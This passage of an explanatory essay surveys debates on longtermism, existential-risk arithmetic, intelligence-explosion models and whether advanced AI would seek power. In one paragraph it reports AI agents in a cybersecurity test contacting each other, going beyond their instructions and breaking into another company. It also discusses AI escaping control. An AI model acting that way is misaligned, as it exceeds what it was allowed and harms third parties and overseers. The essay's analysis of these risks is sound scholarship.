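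His 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", starts from a more modest future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million. If most future minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. He concluded that, even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times more.

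Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, turned this reasoning into a precise claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. They claim that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now, and that it does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They call this axiological strong longtermism, where "axiological" means that it concerns what is good rather than what people must do. They also propose deontic strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what we ought to do.

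They use bed nets against malaria as the near-term benchmark. These save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with estimates of the number of future lives, which range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, a 0.1% probability that ten billion people per century live on Earth for the next billion years is enough to make the expected number of future people 10¹⁴.

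The largest scenarios dominate any such average. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so the odds of the smaller scenarios have almost no effect on the result. The remaining premise is moral. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

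### What constant risk does to the sum

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants the longtermists their ethics and their use of expected value. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he asks whether reducing existential risk is still astronomically valuable if, as many longtermists believe, the risk is high. He starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which each century that humanity survives adds the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r.

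The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life, while at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Survival secures this century, worth v, and a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r, which comes to v/r altogether. The gain is

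fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%, survival is worth 5v, and the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. With r = 0.02, the risk falls from 2% to 1.8%, survival is worth 50v, and the gain is 0.002 × 50v, again 0.1v. A higher risk makes a 10% cut larger in absolute terms, but it shortens the future the cut protects by the same proportion. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only v.

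A gain of 0.1v is still enormous by ordinary standards. If ten billion people live in a century, it is worth a billion lives. But achieving it requires removing a tenth of all existential risk, which would be very hard for any project. Thorstad's example is an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth. In this model, that action is worth a hundredth of a life, so lifting several people out of poverty may well be better.

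Thorstad then changes the model in the longtermists' favour. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by 10% gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut gains 4.5v. Lowering the risk by 10% in every future century at once would gain five-ninths of v. None of these gains is astronomical, and each would be larger if the risk were lower to begin with. So, without further assumptions, people who argue for work on existential risk by stressing how high the risk is may be weakening their own case.

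### Why the case needs a time of perils

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, surviving this century is worth v plus a future worth 999v, or 1,000v in total. The same cut from 20% to 18% then gains 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, two hundred times as much as before.

The table shows the value of that 10% cut for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards. The first column follows from the calculation above, and the other columns are Thorstad's.

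| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the safety that follows has to be nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

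It is not obvious why the risk would fall. Longtermists think it is high because technology has become powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that unity would help only to a limited extent. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as the Indian or Chinese government has now.

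Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at only about 1 in 10,000. An engineered plague could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a hostile superintelligence could follow them there.

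In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside one more argument, that AI itself will end the time of perils, saying it raises too many questions for a single paper. This argument matters most to people who fear AI, because it describes what they expect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that a friendly superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural threats and reduce many of the human-made ones. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on existential risk, thinks that if people get AI right, the other risks will be much more manageable. Torres quotes both men in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) and compares this hope to a *deus ex machina*.

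The same technology is therefore both the greatest danger and the expected rescue, which is why longtermists describe the arrival of superintelligence as a single dangerous transition, with safety afterwards. This also makes their case fragile, because anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible must doubt both the main threat and the main reason to think that surviving the other threats would secure a long future. Thorstad has doubts about the danger as well. He has argued elsewhere against runaway progress in AI, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he disputes the usual reasons for expecting AI to seize power.

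### Thorstad's corrections and a reply

In his second paper on the subject, Thorstad applies this kind of criticism to published estimates. The paper appeared in 2023 as *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and the journal *Ethics* published it in 2024 without "Three" in the title.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the total risk over all of them. Bostrom's cut of one millionth of one percentage point is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk that humanity dies out within a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one millionth of one percent chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must stay below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists assume for this century. A project that lowers the risk only in our own time can't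 keep it that low for ten million centuries.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that if governments spent $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, they would save a year of human life for about 13 cents in the most favourable case. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the project goes from hundreds of times more cost-effective than those charities to less cost-effective.

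The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing destroys humanity. MacAskill's picture of the future includes about 5 × 10¹⁶ people. If the demographers are right, encouraging people to have more children might add more future people than preventing extinction would. Longtermists could instead rely on digital minds programmed to multiply, an option Thorstad leaves readers to judge.

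All three corrections concern facts about risk and population rather than morality, and longtermists can dispute them on the facts. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog does so in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). He supposes only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and only a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first. Together these make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10⁵² lives. He answers the point about population the same way, since even a 1% chance that people fill the available space leaves a vast expected number of people.

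Thorstad's model supports the logic of this reply. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after this one should expect a 10% cut in present risk to gain about 200v, even if the other 99% of the probability adds nothing. That is two thousand times the gain under constant risk. Thorstad's arithmetic therefore defeats the astronomical case only for people who are nearly certain that lasting safety will never come, or who refuse to let a small chance of it decide what they do. A commenter on the post noted that the original argument needed only dangerous technology and a large future, whereas the new one also needs a technology that can remove every other danger, which many people, including funders, will find harder to believe.

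### Living people and politics

Torres objects that this way of thinking makes the suffering of living people look trivial. Bostrom once wrote that even the worst catastrophes in history, including both world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point. By their figures the buttons are equally good, so they would have to toss a coin. Torres fears that people who reason like this could excuse atrocities, and writes that the ideology has "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe".

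Torres also quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying that we can often "simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first hundred or even thousand years. That sentence comes from an earlier version of their paper, and *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, quotes an abstract with similar wording. In the more careful 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill say they do not consider the good people can do in the near future small, only many times smaller than the good they can do in the far future. Their main calculation compares options that do no net harm in the near future, so it neither supports nor rules out killing people now for the sake of people later. A firm prohibition would have to come from another part of ethics, such as a theory of rights.

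The passage Torres finds most damning is in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. It suggests that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Beckstead later limited this conclusion, without retracting the reasoning behind it, in a note saying that he does not think lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first.

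In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2023), the moral philosopher Alice Crary objects to the assumption that we can measure wellbeing from a detached "point of view of the universe" and compare it across continents and millennia. To understand an injustice such as racism, she argues, people have to know its history and how institutions keep it going, and the detached view hides both. She thinks the question longtermists' calculations answer makes no sense, so instead of correcting the calculations, she argues that their "distinctive moral math simply falls apart".

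Her main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill think it is unlikely to cause extinction, so they rank it below AI and engineered diseases, although it is already killing people and driving them from their homes. The solutions they discuss, such as clean energy and agreements to reduce emissions, would leave the present economic system as it is. Crary thinks this helps to explain why billionaires find longtermism attractive, since it lets them see themselves as saviours instead of asking how they came by their money.

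Some effective altruists reply that nothing in their method prevents them from evaluating social movements or using sociologists' qualitative evidence. Crary answers that people who approach injustice in the abstract will miss what those movements are fighting. This is hard to settle in general, but longtermists have sometimes challenged powerful industries. Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, which would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, though it would not change who owns them. Crary asks why a robot takeover should be a bigger priority than the destruction of the environment, but does not examine how likely a takeover is. If AI might soon kill everyone, the people she wants to protect are in danger too.

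### Very small chances

Anyone who maximizes expected value must give up something certain for an almost negligible chance of winning a prize, if the prize is large enough. Philosophers call this well-known weakness fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and may be essential to their argument.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism and goes further. He argues that there is some chance of creating infinite value, so the expected value of the future is infinite and outweighs everything else. A commenter on his post replied that the same chance exists whatever we do. If one choice has infinite expected value, so does every other, and we can no longer use expected value to choose between them.

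A better reply is that the probabilities are often not tiny. Ord's estimate for AI is 1 in 10, and governments spend money on much less likely disasters. One person's donation may change the odds only minutely, but so does one person's vote, and few people think this makes elections unimportant. A rule of ignoring small chances is also risky. If a thousand factories each ignored a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion, there would probably be at least one explosion. These replies work well for a large danger that a society can do something about, but they don't support Bostrom's argument when the change in risk is a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

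Some moral theories deny that many small claims can add up to outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death. On these views, sparing a million people a headache would not justify letting someone die, and a future person whose prospects we improve by a tiny fraction has only a small claim on us. Greaves and MacAskill seem to suggest that such views are too clearly mistaken to be a problem for strong longtermism, but Karri Heikkinen argues that they fail to show this.

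### Effects nobody can foresee

Critics who raise the problem of cluelessness say we cannot know whether our actions will make the distant future better or worse. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government. The driver might instead run over the founder's chief opponent, or the government might have been a bad one.

Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception. We can identify some of the dangers today and do something about them. If we are reasonably confident that the future will be worth having, we can be reasonably confident that preserving it is good, without knowing what it will contain. Thorstad responds that cluelessness also affects the models. If specialists overlooked three factors that change the value of their work by several orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others. This is a reason to distrust precise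 figures for the worth of preventing extinction, including pessimistic ones, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that preventing extinction is good.

Peter Singer writes that if we are living at a turning point in history, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to move things in the right direction as almost anything else. If we are not, he adds, it will have been worth doing anyway. This is sensible advice for someone who has no idea what the turning point will involve, but it is less convincing for someone who has good evidence of a particular danger, since schools and clinics do little to make an AI system safe.

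### People who never exist

Many people believe that it is good to make people happy, but neither good nor bad to create additional happy people. Population ethicists call this the intuition of neutrality. On this view, if no one is born after this century, nobody will have missed out on a life or been wronged by not being born. The 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² possible lives therefore don't count in the calculation, however the arithmetic is corrected.

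Greaves and MacAskill have an answer that does not assume that adding people makes the world better. According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, they argue that we can instead improve the lives of whatever large population is going to exist. An AI system that kept a cruel government in power for thousands of years would harm the people living under it, and preventing this would be good even if it did not change how many people existed.

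But this answer faces the non-identity problem. Large events affect who meets whom and when they have children, so two very different futures would contain different people. Those who lived under the cruel government would never have existed without it, and if their lives were still worth living, it is hard to say that the government made them worse off. Most people still believe that choosing the cruel future would be wrong, which is a reason to doubt that ethics is only about harm to particular individuals. The answer also shifts the question from extinction to the quality of a future in which humanity survives.

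### The case without longtermism

Alexander's 2022 argument, that extinction would kill everyone now alive, does not depend on any view about future generations. Thorstad allows for this kind of argument. He notes that some work on existential risk may be cheap and effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and that his own arguments do little to challenge such work. The intuition of neutrality does not count against Alexander's argument either, because the people who would die already exist.

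Without longtermism, however, the argument depends much more on how likely the disaster is. Suppose that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would remove one hundredth of the chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive. Nobody has measured what such spending achieves, so this figure is illustrative. At $4,000 a life, the same money spent on bed nets would save 250,000 people. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the safety work saves eight million lives in expectation, 32 times as many as the bed nets. If the chance is 0.01%, it saves only 8,000, about a thirtieth as many. The two save equal numbers at a chance of roughly 0.3%.

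A strong longtermist who counts 10¹⁴ future lives would choose the safety work in both cases, since even at 0.01% it saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Someone who counts only people alive today would need to know which figure is more accurate before choosing, and that depends on what AI will be able to do and what it will try to do.

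## Philosophical analysis of the singularity: will AI progress run away?

Many people who fear advanced AI expect it to improve very quickly, because they think AI will soon do the work of improving AI. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. But AI could speed up its own development without causing an explosion, if the problems get harder faster than it gets better at solving them. Philosophers have argued about this for years, and more recently economists have tried to measure it.

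### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in premises in a 2010 paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". In plain words, it goes like this:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

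Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades, and he added to each premise the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, gets in the way. To get from one step to the next, he relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations.

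His evidence for the thesis is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so his success is little evidence of what would happen in the hundredth round of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, which suggests that intelligence is different from skill at designing machines.

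In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a claim that is easier to defend. They argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then have to make decisions in quick succession about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral status of digital minds. Much of their case does not depend on AI improving itself in a loop. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, they expect a century's progress in about a decade even if companies stop adding computing power.

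Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many automated researchers there could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model produces around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That implies 20 million automated researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also doesn't measure how much 20 million researchers would achieve, since many of them would duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments to finish.

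### A model of runaway growth

Better AI does research faster, but the remaining problems get harder with each discovery. Economists measure the balance between these effects with a number, r, which is how many times AI capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI twice as capable works twice as fast.

If r = 2, capability doubles each time total research grows by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.41. Each doubling of capability therefore needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 71% as long (1.41 ÷ 2). If r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, so it takes twice as long even though the AI works twice as fast.

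| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Speed of research, compared with the previous doubling | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Length of successive doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48 |

When r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into the first 41 months. This is a mathematical singularity, which hardly anyone who uses these models takes literally. The important question is whether r is above or below 1. Ideas get harder to find in every column of the table, so critics who point this out have not yet shown that progress will fade.

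### What economists have measured

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three kinds of AI software by comparing how fast the software had improved with the number of research papers published. Their central estimates are all above 1, from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, while the ranges for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, extend below 1, in one case to 0.4. Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. For example, language models depend on a technique inspired by computer vision research, which a count of papers about language leaves out.

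Chan and colleagues used a slightly richer model than the one above to calculate what would happen if r stayed near the average of these estimates. They start from the present rate, at which software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

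The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else runs short. Computing power might well run short, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on it. If the supply of computing power stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew, one standard way of allowing for this would cut every estimate of r to a third of its value, or between 0.4 and 0.6. The explosion would then die out, so changing one assumption within reason can reverse the result.

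In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to answer that question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave conflicting results. The answer depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If the experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the data suggest that software improvements alone cannot set off an explosion. Google DeepMind researchers reviewed earlier estimates in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and thought that r could plausibly be high enough for an explosion, but they did not find the evidence conclusive.

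All these figures describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's AI, which does part of it, already produces an acceleration that would continue without more people or computing power. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests, and calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's engineers are right that AI makes them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate, the gain is only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.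 Two of them write in a note for the AI evaluator METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of machines will keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than that AI will speed up AI research. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives a good example of how these curves can mislead. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026. With that year nearly over,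 the population is a little more than eight billion.

The example also shows how long accelerating growth can last before it stops. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population had grown faster as it got larger. Nobody should expect AI to follow such a curve forever, but a few years of such growth would change a great deal.

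Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept up the doubling only by spending vastly more.

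Those figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as it would if the researchers were programs running on the chips, Moore's law would have accelerated sharply. This comparison is generous to the idea of an explosion, because spending on chip research paid for laboratories and equipment as well as people, and adding AI researchers would not add those.

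Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work instantly but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would go only ten times faster. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, the research group behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, sets out an economists' version of this argument. On one assumption about how heavily research depends on computing power, an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirty-fold. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

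These arguments are much stronger against infinite growth than against danger. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year without any runaway process. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck would still allow a tenfold speed-up.

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, for reasons such as physical limits and the expense of making chips. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But nobody knows whether such limits would stop AI just above human ability or far beyond it.

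Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other difficult tasks. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Ord replies that whether improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so if a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so neither description is the correct one. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also makes it unclear what people mean when they predict machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than humans.

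Ord has a separate reason to doubt a true singularity, in which capability becomes infinite by a particular date. AI improves in rounds, with one system helping to build the next. However much each round achieves, a singularity would require the rounds to keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero, and Ord thinks this is very unlikely. If AI progress does take off, he finds it plausible that it would speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. He adds that no measurement over a limited period can show for certain whether an explosion will happen, because growth may behave differently later. This applies to Thorstad's figures for past research as much as to estimates that put r above 1.

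### Will slow adoption protect us?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would quickly transform the world. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. In a presentation of the same name, Narayanan separates the invention of a new method, such as the language model, from the products that companies build with it and from its spread through society. The later stages are slow because companies have to develop products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

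Since then they have left more room for an intelligence explosion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI improving itself. He added that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November that they were founding an institute that will study, among other things, the prospects for such self-improvement. They now call advanced AI transformative, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of AI progress will.

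Slow adoption of AI is a better reason to be calm about jobs than about attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They propose making society more resilient, because they expect attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands to fail. They argue that the methods for building it are well known and that rival states can catch up within months.

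Their argument also gives little reassurance about AI companies, which adopt new AI faster than anyone. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately, and that outsiders might not find out. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If such a system escaped its developers' control, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would make no difference.

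### Is AGI a coherent goal?

Some critics think the whole debate rests on a confused concept. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody could test an AGI for safety. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device for a particular use under particular conditions. An AGI has no such specification because it is supposed to do any task in any setting, so passing a set of tests would not show that it was safe. Gebru and Torres want developers to build AI for well-defined purposes instead.

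People who fear AI can accept all of this. If nobody can show that a system is safe, there is good reason to worry about the companies trying to build it, and some of those who fear extinction also want to stop them. However, giving a system a well-defined task may not be enough to make it safe. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents contacted one another, went beyond their instructions and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that the agents ran on the kind of general-purpose model they object to.

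At ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They described six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word for different goals and think they agree.
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague definitions make claims about progress hard to test.
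- **Presuming value-neutrality:** choices about what AI should be for look like purely technical ones.
- **Goal lottery:** a goal can win because of money, circumstances or luck, whatever its merits.
- **Generality debt:** researchers put off deciding what a system should do by saying that it will be general.
- **Normalized exclusion:** people outside the field, including those whom AI affects, have little say in its goals.

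Some critics recommend that AI research adopt more specific and more varied goals, and that more people take part in choosing them. These are sensible criticisms of how the field sets its aims, but we can't judge from them whether the results will be dangerous, since a company can choose a badly defined goal for bad reasons and still build something very powerful while pursuing it.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard AGI as hype, and think that people who warn of all-powerful AI help to advertise it. Companies do exaggerate. In May 2026 Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, and Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the "single" prompt was thousands of lines long. But they also thought the project added to the evidence that agents can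 work for very long periods without getting stuck. We can't judge what AI systems can do just by showing that companies exaggerate, and these systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

Other critics make a similar complaint about the word "superintelligence", which President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 he would like to use as the new name for AI. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that such words distort people's understanding and direct public concern to the wrong things. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this "dream of the '90s" still shapes the debate. That origin may explain why people talk about AI as they do, but it doesn't affect the value of r.

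### Does the danger argument need the word AGI?

Chan and colleagues ask whether AI that can do AI research would speed up progress so much that the people who are supposed to oversee it could not keep up. Their argument does not rely on a definition of AGI. Whether AI can do AI research is much easier to check than whether it is generally intelligent, because research consists of particular tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, and anyone with access to a laboratory can see whether people or AI systems are doing them.

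The phrase "recursive self-improvement" may replace one vague term with another. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote of OpenAI's enthusiasm for it, "I think it's their new AGI". According to the METR note, some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own development, and others only for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid it as a technical term. They define the acceleration they are looking for and list figures that AI companies could publish to help people detect it, such as the split of research spending between staff and computing power.

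The argument still depends on AI's abilities being fairly broad. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at others. Ord shows that a narrow measure can mislead. If we judge AI by how long it can work before it makes a mistake, an AI that stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test gets an infinite score, although it may still lack creativity or be unable to learn on the job. An explosion in AI research would therefore not automatically produce AI that outdoes people in nearly every field.

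AI could be dangerous long before that, though some dangers would arrive sooner than others. Breaking into computers takes similar skills to writing software, so an AI that was rapidly improving at AI research would probably get better at hacking too. Progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments. Anthropic, which is working towards AI that can build its own successors, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that such AI might make it harder for people to stay in control. Whether they would lose control depends partly on what the AI would try to do.

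## Philosophical analysis of the alignment problem: would advanced AI seek power?

People who fear advanced AI usually expect it to pursue a goal that its makers did not intend, and to take control of the world because control would help it reach that goal, not because it hates anyone. They often add that people would get only one chance to correct the mistake. Some philosophers accept that power is useful for almost any purpose but deny that this is enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

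### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

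Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a truly intelligent being would see how pointless this was. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's indifference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there may be moral truths that would move any fully rational being, and a machine could lack the ability to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals.

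The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal, or which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, criticises one defence of the thesis for refuting only the extreme view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. Someone can reject that view and still expect most such machines to have decent goals.

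Bostrom also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one with human values. That was a reasonable guess when people imagined programmers writing a machine's goals by hand, but it is less obviously true of systems that learn from human writing.

### Why different goals call for the same means

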